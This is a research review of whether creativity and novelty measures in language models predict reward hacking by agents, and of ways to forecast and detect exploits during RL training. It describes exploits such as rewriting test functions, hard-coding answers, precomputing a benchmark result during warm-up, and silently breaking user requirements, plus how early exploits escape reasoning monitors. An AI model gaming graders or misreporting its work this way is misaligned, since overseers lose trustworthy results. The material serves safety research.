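Studies that compare answers to the same request find that chat models repeat themselves. *NoveltyBench* (2025) asked 20 leading models for several answers to each prompt and found that their answers varied much less than those of human writers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different companies' models also give very similar answers to open-ended questions. Newer and larger models are not necessarily more varied. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) reports that smaller model families often did best on its creativity test, while advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers. *CreativeBench* (2026) similarly reports that larger models become more correct and less divergent.

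Nakajima and colleagues suspect that the cause is *post-training*, when developers turn a model that continues text into a helpful assistant. If so, post-training might lower a model's novelty score in chat without reducing its ability to find new strategies, and a low score would then be falsely reassuring.

A novelty score based on a few chats could fall steeply even if an agent can still find unusual strategies. Suppose a model gives its standard answer to a request 60 percent of the time, and post-training raises that to 99 percent. The chance that two users both get the standard answer rises from 36 to 98 percent, so the score falls. But an agent that makes 1,000 attempts at a task will still produce about ten unusual ones, and if an automatic test checks each attempt, the agent needs only one to succeed.

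If one unusual attempt in 400 contains a particular strategy, post-training lowers the chance of finding it at least once in 1,000 attempts from 63 to 2.5 percent. This estimate assumes that post-training narrows the model's behaviour equally in every kind of work and that attempts are independent. Both assumptions are probably false for agents. An agent can usually see its earlier attempts and their scores, so it can avoid repeating what failed, while a chatbot answering separate users cannot. Developers also reward different things in different kinds of training. Rewarding agreeable answers may make chats more alike, while rewarding passed tests encourages a coding agent to keep trying approaches until one works.

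Existing results are consistent with such a split. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks raised the exploit rate in all four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, although the researchers already knew of the loopholes. GPT-5 has had extensive post-training as a chat assistant, yet its solutions to the Kaggle tasks were further from the human record than the gold medallists' solutions, and they moved further away as runs continued. The Qwen agent in the same framework showed no such trend. But GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B differ in size and many other ways besides post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

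*CreativeBench* found that reasoning ability mainly helps models explore under constraints and does less to help them combine ideas from different places. Post-training could therefore make a model better at finding ways around a strict test without changing other kinds of invention. To test this, researchers would have to measure both the variety of a model's chats and the strategies it finds as an agent, before and after post-training, with the same tools and number of attempts, which no known study has done.

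## Whether novelty in chat and games carries over to agents' work

There is no direct test of whether novelty in chat or games predicts unanticipated strategies in agents' work. The closest comparisons use some other property of the model as the predictor. *SpecBench* (2026), for example, measures how much better coding agents do on tests they can see than on hidden ones, and compares this gap with the models' general knowledge. Models with more general knowledge had smaller gaps, but even the strongest models had some gap.

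The case for carry-over therefore needs separate evidence that novelty in one kind of chat goes with novelty in other kinds, that it persists when the model works with tools towards a goal, and that it leads to strategies nobody foresaw. Researchers have studied in some detail how creativity varies across kinds of text, but they know much less about the second and third points.

### A single creativity factor

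If small and large discoveries come from the same process, some models should be more inventive than others at every kind of task. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested this on 83 language models from 22 providers. They screened 3,101 papers, found 497 creativity tests, and adapted 67 text datasets so that any model could take them. In one, the model lists ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible. In another, it explains how to open a misaligned desk drawer with items such as a keyring, a hand towel and an ice cube tray. The datasets cover six domains: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour.

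Each dataset keeps its original scoring method, so the raw scores aren't comparable. The researchers converted them into standard scores, which show how far a model is above or below the average model, and averaged these within each domain. They then used *factor analysis*, a method that looks for hidden traits that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If pupils who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry and statistics, a single trait, "mathematical ability", can account for much of the pattern. With one trait, the score of model $i$ in domain $d$ is

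$$z_{id}=\lambda_d\,c_i+e_{id}.$$

Here $c_i$ is the model's level of the trait, $\lambda_d$ (the *loading*) is how strongly the domain depends on it, and $e_{id}$ is everything else.

A number called the *eigenvalue* measures how much variation a factor accounts for, in units of one domain's variation. Six domains have six units in total. If every pair of domains had the same correlation $r$, the largest eigenvalue would be $1+5r$:

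| Correlation between any two domains | Largest eigenvalue | Share of all variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 58% |
| 0.78 | 4.9 | 82% |
| 1 | 6 | 100% |

Beaty and colleagues found that a single factor, with an eigenvalue of 4.89, explained 81.5 percent of the variation across six measures. No other factor had an eigenvalue as high as 0.5, and all six measures had loadings between 0.87 and 0.94 on the first factor. Knowing how well a model produces metaphors therefore allows a good guess at how it ranks for scientific ideas.

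The shared-process view depends on a general trait like that, but the models in this study only answered prompts and did not work as agents. The researchers also say that *transformational* creativity, in which a model changes the space of possible ideas instead of recombining existing ones, is harder to assess. Transformational creativity is close to Boden's third kind of surprise, an idea that seems impossible until someone has it, and some unanticipated strategies are surprising in that way.

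### Separate tests agree much less

An earlier study found much weaker links. In *CreativityPrism*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models eight tasks in divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas, such as uses for a bottle), creative writing, and maths and coding. They separately scored quality, novelty and diversity (how much a model's answers differ from one another).

Models that did well on one measure of quality or diversity tended to do well on the others, even in different tasks, but the novelty measures correlated poorly with each other. For example, one novelty measure records how sharply the meaning shifts between neighbouring sentences of a story, and another records whether a program solves a coding problem differently from known solutions. The correlation between these two was −0.25, although with only 17 models that is compatible with no relation at all.

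Hou and colleagues explain the disagreement by asking "novel compared to what?" Readers can judge whether an answer is coherent by reading it, and can measure diversity by comparing a model's answers with each other. But judging novelty requires an outside standard, which changes from task to task. The standard might be everything people have written, the known solutions to a problem, or the uses of a bottle that first come to mind.

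The results for two of the models show what this could mean for an early warning. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Divergent thinking | Creative writing | Maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Of these tasks, divergent-thinking prompts most resemble the casual chats in which people notice micro-novelties. A small, freely available model almost matches GPT-4.1 on them, but GPT-4.1 scores twice as high in maths and coding, which matter more for an agent. Across all 17 models, the largest had no significant advantage in divergent thinking.

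One of the coding tasks is closer to agents' work because it forbids familiar techniques, such as a certain type of loop, and the model has to find another method. But the model still only writes an answer, with no files to search and no grader to tamper with.

#### Why the two studies can both be right

The studies disagree less than they seem to, because one compares averages over many tests and the other compares individual measures. Averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each test. If any two tests have a correlation of $r$, then the averages of two separate sets of $n$ tests have a correlation of

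$$r_{\text{averages}}=\frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

The 67 datasets cover six domains, or about eleven datasets per domain. If every pair of datasets had a correlation of only 0.25, the domain averages would have a correlation of 0.79, which is about what the 81.5 percent figure implies. A strong general factor can therefore exist even when individual tests are only weakly correlated. A developer might learn something about a model's general creativity by running dozens of varied tests, but would learn very little from noticing an odd joke.

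The general factor may also reflect quality more than novelty. About three-quarters of the datasets in the full AGC-Bench collection are scored by fixed formulas, such as checking whether an answer matches a reference, so a model can often score well by being right. Beaty and colleagues found a single factor both in these datasets and in those scored by language models, but neither set measures novelty alone.

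A smaller part of their study comes closer to doing so. They used embeddings to score answers only on novelty and diversity, for five tasks that included listing uses for a brick and writing short stories. The resulting ranking of 80 models had a correlation of 0.56 with the main one. Ministral 8B, a small model, rose from 69th to 3rd, for example, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 14th to last. A developer choosing which models to watch would have picked very different ones depending on which scores they used.

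### How much of the score is general ability

A creativity score that only reflected how capable a model is would have little incremental validity. Beaty and colleagues compared their overall score with several other measures:

| Measure | Models compared | Rank correlation with the creativity score |
|---|---|---|
| Letter-string puzzles (fluid reasoning) | 82 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 57 | 0.62 |
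| Model size, where published | 42 | 0.69 |
| Index of agents' tasks | 67 | 0.75 |
| Index of overall intelligence | 74 | 0.77 |
| Index of coding | 69 | 0.78 |

In the letter-string puzzles, a model must work out the rule that turns one string into another, with a shuffled alphabet so that it can't rely on memory. When the researchers controlled for performance on these puzzles, a single factor still explained 76.8 percent of the remaining variation. They conclude that creativity in models is related to reasoning and knowledge but separable from them. They may be right, but one puzzle test captures only part of general ability, and the broader indexes are more closely related to the creativity score.

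The correlation of 0.75 between models' creativity scores and their success on agents' tasks is the closest these studies come to evidence of carry-over. However, the index of agents' tasks counts any success, including one achieved by routine methods, so it does not measure unforeseen strategies. Creativity scores correlate slightly more strongly with the coding index, so general ability may explain all three scores. The study does not report whether the creativity score helps predict agents' behaviour once their capability is known.

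Models with high creativity scores tend to know more, and in *SpecBench* the models that knew more had smaller reward-hacking gaps. These two correlations don't establish that more creative models exploit less. If creativity has a correlation of 0.62 with knowledge, and knowledge has one of, say, −0.6 with the gap, the correlation between creativity and the gap could be anything from −1.00 to 0.26. The gap also covers more than deliberate exploits, because a weak model that writes fragile code to satisfy the visible tests will fail the hidden ones too.

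#### Asking for creativity

Instructions affect novelty a great deal. Beaty and colleagues gave 18 models the same five tasks twice, once with an instruction to "be creative" and once with an instruction to "be effective". In a separate experiment, they switched the reasoning mode of ten models on and off. They measured each effect as the average change divided by how much the change varied between models. The creativity instruction had an effect of 1.40 and reasoning an effect of 0.34, about a quarter as large. (On this measure, a modest change that is nearly the same in every model can count for more than a larger but uneven one.)

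The researchers take this as evidence that their scores respond to creativity more than to reasoning. It also means a low novelty score in ordinary chats may show only that nobody asked for anything unusual. An agent's instructions are usually closer to "be effective" because they tell it to get something done, so its score under a "be creative" prompt may not predict much about how it will behave at work. A difficult task could still push it towards unusual methods without that prompt. Instructions seem to matter for exploits as well, since EleutherAI's Qwen models picked up exploits very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for some.

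### What creativity tests predict in people

Psychologists have long asked, similarly, whether people who think of many uses for a brick go on to create notable things. The link is positive but weak. *Divergent Thinking and Creative Achievement*, by Said-Metwaly, Taylor and colleagues, includes a 1969 study that tested 46 gifted pupils and looked at their achievements seven years later. Another study it includes measured divergent thinking and achievement at the same time in 61 children in their second year of school, which shows whether the two go together but not whether the test predicts later achievement. Intelligence tests do little better as predictors. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, combined 30 studies and found a correlation of 0.16 with creative achievement. Even when the same people take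 two creativity tests, their scores may be only weakly related. In *Gender Differences in the Distribution of Creativity Scores*, 16 of 18 correlations between divergent thinking and creative problem solving were too small to distinguish from chance, and the other two were below 0.2.

Models may not follow the same pattern. On the five tasks that both people and models took, Beaty and colleagues found that performance on one task predicted performance on the others better for models than for people. Creativity is also more closely tied to intelligence in models. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) found a correlation of 0.25 across 112 studies of people. In models, the correlation between creativity and fluid reasoning was 0.55. Part of the difference may come from how much models vary. A comparison that includes both very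 small and very large models will produce strong correlations between almost any two abilities, much as a study of people aged 3 to 30 would find that taller people know more words.

### Shortcuts and new ideas in agents' research

There is less evidence about games than about chat. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses text versions of small grid-based games in which the agent sees one reward while a hidden score records whether it behaved safely. Leading models that had no training on the games often earned a high visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. When the researchers trained smaller models by reinforcement learning, they settled on nearby rewards before they had ever tried the safe approach. Prompts to explore more did not solve the problem.

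Here the exploits came from too little exploration, the opposite of what one would expect if inventiveness drove them. A novelty score would probably have fallen as the models settled into the exploit. The paper leaves open whether the results carry over to agents that use tools or write code.

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for new ideas in agents' work. The researchers gave seven models 36 research and engineering tasks, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, with 2 to 12 hours for each run. Each model tried each task three times, and the researchers kept the best attempt, which left 252 solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these into eight categories using the code changes and the agents' notes, and people reviewed every solution it had labelled a novel approach.

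Only three solutions kept that label. The largest category, with 111, consisted of several established techniques combined. Another 16 were shortcuts that exploited the evaluation, and GPT-5.5 produced eight of them. The three novel approaches came from other models:

- GLM-5.2 built a circuit for comparing numbers that needed no spare bits for intermediate results.
- Kimi-K2.7-Code predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things were moving and correcting the remainder.
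- LongCat-2.0 found a few bits in a neural network's normalisation layers that acted as a bottleneck for the whole network.

In each of the three, the model used a particular feature of the task and combined familiar components in a way that standard approaches would not suggest. None involved a new basic technique. Requiring this kind of novelty is a much stricter standard than distance from earlier solutions, on which GPT-5 had outscored gold medallists in Bhushan and colleagues' study.

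Three cases are too few to show that the models that find exploits are different from the models that find new ideas. If all seven models were equally likely to produce a novel approach, all three approaches would come from different models 61 percent of the time, and none would come from GPT-5.5 63 percent of the time. Chance alone would usually produce this result, which is equally compatible with a moderate link, positive or negative, between inventiveness and exploits.

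GPT-5.5's share of the shortcuts is harder to attribute to luck. If each of the 16 shortcuts were equally likely to come from any model, GPT-5.5 would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing eight or more. But shortcuts may cluster in a few tasks with weak graders. Some of the 16 could also be mislabelled, because Li and colleagues describe human review only for the novel approaches.

Keeping only the best attempt also distorts the counts. A successful shortcut raises the score, so it is more likely to be kept, while an original idea that scores slightly worse than a routine solution is dropped. The categories don't overlap, so a highly original shortcut would count as a shortcut and not as a novel approach. The researchers don't say which shortcuts surprised them.

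In another part of the study, an exploit carried over between tasks. The researchers had each model write down lessons from one task and use them in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a trick it called "semantic mocking". When a later task asked it to speed up a standard calculation called SHA-256, it computed the answer during the warm-up and returned it when the timing began. Its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the calculation was no faster. Anyone who read the lesson could have predicted this, but a novelty score for the model's conversations would have given no information about graders or warm-ups.

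### Habits that persist across everyday tasks

Micro-novelty can predict something only if models have tendencies that persist from one set of tasks to another. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that they do. In the study, 18 models acted as agents on 86 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip. They had web search, a tool for running code, and a simulated user who answered questions and gave feedback. A language model then labelled each of the 4,644 runs on 23 aspects of behaviour, including when the agent asked the user questions and what it did when the user's requirements conflicted.

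The researchers built a profile of each model from some of the tasks and tried to match it to profiles built from the rest. With a tenth of the tasks, about nine, the closest match was the same model 80 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for random guessing. The closest match was from the same family of models 99 percent of the time. With half of the tasks, it was the same model 90 percent of the time.

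The habits were also hard to change by training. Training a small Gemma model on runs by Claude Opus 5 hardly moved its profile towards Claude's. Prompting had mixed results. An instruction to use many decorative symbols raised the share of cases in which a larger Gemma model did so from 16.5 to 98.4 percent, but an instruction about how to narrate its work raised the target behaviour only from 0.6 to 2.7 percent.

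This stability holds for the same habits in similar tasks, but an early warning would need one kind of behaviour to predict another, and the results for that are less encouraging. Knowing what an agent did on one of the 23 aspects reduced the uncertainty about another by 3.4 percent on average. For instance, how clearly an agent named its sources was almost no help in predicting how it dealt with missing information. About a fifth of the pairs of aspects had at least a medium association, so some habits go together, but researchers would have to identify which ones.

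Song and colleagues similarly criticise personality tests for models because a high openness score does not show whether an agent will explore several alternatives or commit early to one. The same could be true of a novelty score from chat. Asking models how they behave is not reliable either. When 14 models answered multiple-choice questions about their own typical behaviour, they correctly identified their most frequent behaviour about half the time, while random answers would have been right a third of the time.

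The 23 aspects describe ways of working and don't measure how unusual an approach is, but one of them, how a model responds when it can't meet all the user's requirements, resembles what happens in some exploits. Most GPT and Claude models explained the conflict and offered an alternative. Qwen's models and especially Google's more often broke or changed a requirement without making that clear. In Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also had a far higher rate of reward hacking than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The two studies used different versions of the models, and a comparison of two companies proves little, but it suggests that a habit closely related to an exploit may be a better warning sign of it than general originality.

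### Novelty that comes from the user

Agents outside the laboratory also have users, who choose their instructions and source material. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network where AI agents configured by people post and reply to one another. For 30,076 regularly active agents, they used embeddings to measure how much an agent's posts varied within a week, how far they were from the most similar posts by other agents, and how far they were from posts by people on Reddit.

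The agents' posts were much less varied than people's. The average distance between two posts by the same author in a week was about 0.49 for agents and 0.79 for Reddit users. For agents, this distance fell by 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. A developer comparing a new agent with one that had been running for a month could therefore mistake an effect of age for a difference between models.

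An agent's rank among its contemporaries was steadier, with a correlation of about 0.7 from one week to the next. Agents with more varied posts also tended to differ more from other agents (correlation 0.70). But distance from other agents was uncorrelated with distance from human writing (−0.01). An agent can therefore stand out on Moltbook while writing about things people discuss every day, so Hou and colleagues' question, "novel compared to what?", matters here too.

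To find out why some agents stayed novel, Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 users and surveyed 53. Users whose agents had varied posts more often valued originality for its own sake. In the survey, 69 percent of them said they judged their agent partly by its originality, compared with 39 percent of users whose agents had less varied posts. One interviewee, whose agent was in the top 2 percent for variety, had talked with it at length about books and personal experiences, which the interviewee described as giving it "a library card". Another gave an agent the narrow subject of food affordability, then broadened it to finance when the replies became repetitive. A user whose agent had less varied posts wanted consistency and no unpleasant surprises.

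Users with more varied agents adjusted them about as often as other users did, but they changed different things. Among users who had made a change, 39 percent of those with more varied agents had most recently changed the model settings, tools or information sources, compared with 6 percent of the others. The others more often edited the agent's memory or stored context. Novelty may also spread between agents. In weeks when a community had more novel agents than usual, its other agents' posts were slightly more varied, although both sets of agents could have been reacting to the same events.

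These are associations among a small group of volunteers, and the researchers had selected the agents for their novelty. The 11 interviewees were all men, and most worked in technology. Moltbook agents also post text for an audience, so the study included no task that an agent could complete in an unforeseen way. Still, the study points to a practical difficulty in scoring deployed agents, because a high score may partly reflect a user's unusual reading habits, and the same model may not score as high in a job where someone else writes the instructions. Lai and colleagues could not fully separate the user's influence from the model's, because the agents ran on a variety of models that changed over time.

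## Whether early traces predict when an exploit takes hold

Studies of chats and games provide little evidence about when a particular exploit will appear. Developers can get more direct evidence during training from the first rare instances of the exploit itself. Counting these instances should help predict when the exploit will take hold because, under the formula for how an exploit spreads, a rarer exploit takes longer to reach a majority.

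### A rare word in a forest story

Jessica Li tested this idea in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post from Prime Intellect, an AI company that hosts RL training. Li had a small Llama model write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using one particular word. Each run rewarded a different word and lasted 100 training steps.

| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half of the stories contained it |
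|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Words that were rarer at the start took longer to spread. Above an initial rate of about 1 percent, each doubling of that rate shortened the time by three to five steps. "Tuesday" was in 47.7 percent of stories when the run ended and was still spreading, and Li concludes that rarity slows an exploit but doesn't make it safe. However, the test didn't cover very low initial rates. Even without any training, "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in the run's 12,800 stories, so training always had some examples to reinforce.

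The percentages for the three rarest words also exactly match one, two and three occurrences in 640 stories. If Li calculated them from those counts, the true rate for "Tuesday" could be from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115, and its place in the ranking could be due to chance.

In other runs, Li kept the hidden word the same ("silver") and changed the reward for the visible task. The task was to write a short text under constraints, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. When the model got credit only for meeting every constraint at once, which it almost never managed, "silver" reached half of the texts after 38 steps. When it got partial credit for seven constraints and could improve gradually, this took 77 steps. With only the easiest constraint active, which the model met from the start, it took 47 steps, much the same as when it had to meet every constraint. The prompts were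 identical, so "silver" was equally rare at the start of each run, yet the number of steps varied by a factor of two.

### 325 training runs

Deng and colleagues studied onset on a much larger scale, using coding problems instead of stories. They recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 *recipes*, each a combination of starting model, problem order, and settings such as the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model. The models made more than 19.3 million attempts.

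Deng and colleagues left one of two loopholes open in each run. In 305 runs, they told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its program but did not show the function, so the model could write its own lenient version. In the other 20 runs, the model could see a few example tests, and a program that passed only those examples still earned the full reward. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts are exploits.

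A higher initial rate did not reliably mean an earlier onset. Some models that exploited more often before training took much longer to reach the halfway point, while others that had rarely done so picked up the exploit quickly. Changing only the order of the problems, the number of attempts or the learning rate also shifted the onset for the same starting model. Even repeated runs of the same recipe had different onsets.

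This seems to contradict Li's table, which Deng and colleagues cite as evidence that the initial rate is informative. But Li's six words all competed with the same task in the same model, so little besides their rarity could affect the timing. Deng and colleagues compared runs that also differed in how much reward honest work received. Suppose agent A initially exploits in 1 percent of its attempts, and its honest programs pass 80 percent of the time. Agent B initially exploits in 0.1 percent, and its honest programs pass 20 percent of the time. By the formula from the section on training pressure, exploits reach a majority after 21 rounds in A and after 5 in B, although they started ten times rarer in B. Li's runs with "silver" support the same conclusion.

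*From Rebound to Remedy* adds experimental evidence from two models that stopped rewriting the tests early in training and later went back to it. When the researchers switched to easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to rewriting tests, but the Llama model solved fewer of them and did go back. The researchers also limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models went back to rewriting tests.

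### How SimHack makes a forecast

Because the initial rate is not enough to predict when an exploit takes hold, Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, that takes the whole training recipe into account. For each problem $i$ at training step $t$, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, an exploit or something else, written together as $S_{i,t}$. It doesn't run a language model. They estimated the starting values for the run_tests() loophole from 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, about a million in all, so even an exploit with a chance of 1 in 100,000 would probably have shown up several times.

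At each simulated step, the recipe determines which problems come up and how many attempts the model makes at each. SimHack draws an outcome for every attempt at random from the stored probabilities. It then uses this batch of outcomes, $B_t$, to update the probabilities for all the problems:

$$S_{t+1}\ \propto\ \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t+\beta(B_t).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each probability has its own multiplier, and $\propto$ means that SimHack rescales the results so that each problem's three probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The added term $\beta$ can create new ones, including on problems that were not in the batch, so a successful exploit on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. SimHack learns from a few real training runs how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the outcomes.

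An outcome's influence depends on how its reward $q_r$ compares with the rewards for other attempts at the same problem, which have mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$a_r=\frac{q_r-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

In these environments, a program gets a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a hard problem, and all of them compile. If only one passes, and it's an exploit, its weight is about 3.9. If seven honest programs also pass, the exploit's weight drops to 1. If all 15 other programs pass honestly, every reward is the same and the exploit gets no weight. As in the simpler formula, exploits gain the most when honest attempts fail.

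SimHack applies its updates to log-odds, the logarithms of ratios between probabilities, and smooths them over several steps. Suppose attempts at a problem are at first 20 percent correct, 1 percent exploits and 79 percent other failures, and training steadily raises the log-odds of an exploit over an ordinary failure. Exploits make up 7 percent of attempts after a rise of 2, 36 percent after a rise of 4 and 80 percent after a rise of 6. The pressure is constant, but the first third of the rise would hardly show in the raw counts from a small sample.

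#### How accurate it was

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the smaller model under one recipe. They then used it to predict the onset for the larger model under eight recipes, simulating 100 runs for each. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 percent on average, and the predicted order of the recipes had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual order.

For comparison, predicting the onset in five real runs of each recipe from five other real runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5 percent and a correlation of 0.67. SimHack could do better because onsets vary a lot between runs, and five runs are too few to average this out. It also takes less computing time when there are several recipes to compare, since the ten small reference runs took about as much as three runs of the larger model.

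The headline figure slightly overstates SimHack's accuracy. For the recipe with the lowest learning rate, both methods had zero error, probably because exploits never reached half of the attempts and the researchers then recorded the final step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9 percent. SimHack was also not much better than the real runs at predicting the 20th percentile, the point by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, and it was worse on three of the eight recipes. A developer who wants to stop training before an exploit takes over would care more about these early runs than about the median.

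The main test covered only the run_tests() loophole and one family of models. EleutherAI found that model families differ in how readily their hacking carries over to new problems, so developers would probably have to refit SimHack for another family.

Its forecasts were still useful for choosing the order of training problems. The researchers designed several new orderings and picked the four that looked best in simulation. In real training, exploits took hold 96.6 percent later on average with these than with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first, a common practice, made exploits take hold early, perhaps because the hard problems were then grouped at the end, where few honest solutions competed with the exploit.

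SimHack also showed that a rare early trace can be the one that spreads. Most programs that passed only the visible examples were wrong solutions that happened to fit them. Programs with the expected answers written in were much rarer, but they eventually took over. In the problem that SimHack ranked as most likely to spread exploits to other problems, one such program returned the right answers to three examples and zero for everything else. A developer who counted every program that passed only the examples would have counted mostly harmless mistakes.

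### The first exploits can look like accidents

SimHack starts from exploits that already occur often enough to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate how likely an exploit is before it occurs at all in ordinary samples. The researchers wrote the first few words of the model's reasoning, choosing words that lean towards an exploit. They counted how often an exploit followed, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to start that way by itself. If the model would write a certain opening once in a million attempts, and half of the continuations lead to an exploit, that opening contributes one exploit per two million attempts.

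Early in training, these estimates were hundreds to about 100,000 times too low. But their trend over the first few saved versions of a model perfectly separated the six cases in which an exploit later exceeded 10 percent of attempts from the ten in which it did not. Eight of those ten, however, came from models that had not trained on exploits at all, so the test mostly distinguished one kind of training from another, as EleutherAI acknowledges. EleutherAI also trained the models by imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

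The estimates were low because the method looks for exploits that follow from reasoning about exploits, and most of the earliest ones didn't. At one early point in training, the reasoning behind 62.5 percent of the 56 observed exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", so a monitor that searched for suspicious reasoning would have missed most of them. That share fell to 16.7 percent later, when exploits were common. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental, the result of innocent reasoning that happened to produce exploiting code.

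Four of the exploit types did not appear in any ordinary sample until the model was well into training. These were generally more complicated than the others.

### Signs inside the model

Even if early exploits are too few or too ordinary to notice, there may be earlier signs in what the model has learned. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for such signs in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, which they trained with a weak set of tests that had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that compares as equal to anything. They counted an attempt as an exploit if it scored at least 80 percent on the weak tests and below 10 percent on a complete set.

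At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model the same set of exploiting programs. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what could explain any difference. Two other language models graded the answers. The *probe score* is the share of programs for which all three answers got a high grade.

The model could judge correctness by about step 27, predict test results by step 47 and explain the loopholes by step 103. Sustained exploiting, which the researchers define as exploits in at least 25 percent of attempts at two consecutive checks, began at about step 164. The probe score passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier. The researchers chose this threshold after the fact, though they report the same order with nearby values.

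They also checked whether the probe score adds predictive information beyond the current exploit rate, which few studies in this field do. The table shows how often the model was exploiting 20 steps later, by current exploit rate and probe score.

| Current exploit rate | Low probe score | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| In between | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15 to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

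A model that rarely exploited but had a high probe score would therefore go on to exploit more than one that already exploited fairly often but had a low score, so counting exploits alone would have ranked the two in the wrong order.

A low exploit count can also give false reassurance after a repair. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already exploiting weak tests to the complete tests, its exploit rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but its probe score hardly changed. After 80 steps they restored the weak tests, and sustained exploiting returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The probe score can raise false alarms too, since it stayed high for those 80 steps while the model behaved well. A model that can explain why a bad program would pass is also a good code reviewer. A high score shows that a model could exploit a loophole, but whether it does so still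 depends on the reward.

The researchers found signs of the same three abilities in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. These signs appeared a few steps before the corresponding answers did. But the researchers identified them using a version of the model from step 200, after exploits had taken hold, so a developer could use the resulting detector on a later run but not on the same one. The probe questions have a similar limitation because they require a collection of exploiting programs from the start.

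#### Two other meanings of "early"

Other studies report early internal signs, though not always early in training. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) looked for signs early in a single response. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of ordinary and reward-hacking examples. A classifier then estimated from the activations, token by token, whether the model was reward hacking. It learned only from models trained on 0 or 100 percent hacking examples, but its estimates for the mixtures in between still mostly matched GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers.

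The signal was strongest near the beginning of the reasoning in the Llama model and then faded, but in the Qwen model it rose towards the end. A monitor that read only the first part of each response would therefore work for Llama but often fail on Qwen. Wilhelm and colleagues tested one set of reward-hacking tasks and monitored only models that had finished training. Their method could help someone decide which run to interrupt, but it does not forecast when an exploit will spread during training.

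Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a sign that was early in another sense, which they report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, also gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared activations in GPT-4o before and after this training and identified an internal feature, which they call the "toxic persona", that responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehaviour in the retrained models.

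The researchers then varied how much of the training data was bad. The feature became more active when only 5 percent of the examples were bad, while the models still scored 0 percent on the misalignment test. Visible misalignment appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. A developer who suspected some bad data could therefore use the feature as a more sensitive test. But these results compare amounts of bad data, not training steps, so they do not show when misalignment would emerge in one continuous run.

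Wang and colleagues also say that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and had a set of questions that reliably brought it out. The feature had not been chosen to detect reward hacking, but it was more active in a model that had learned to reward-hack on coding problems, even though that model scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test.

### From a small test to a large deployment

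Once training is over, rare behaviours can still appear because of the sheer number of runs. Suppose an agent has a 1-in-10,000 chance of using a particular exploit in each run. The chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}.$$

If an exploit occurs in one of every 10,000 runs on average, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 10 percent chance of finding it. In a million runs, the exploit is practically certain to appear, with 100 cases expected.

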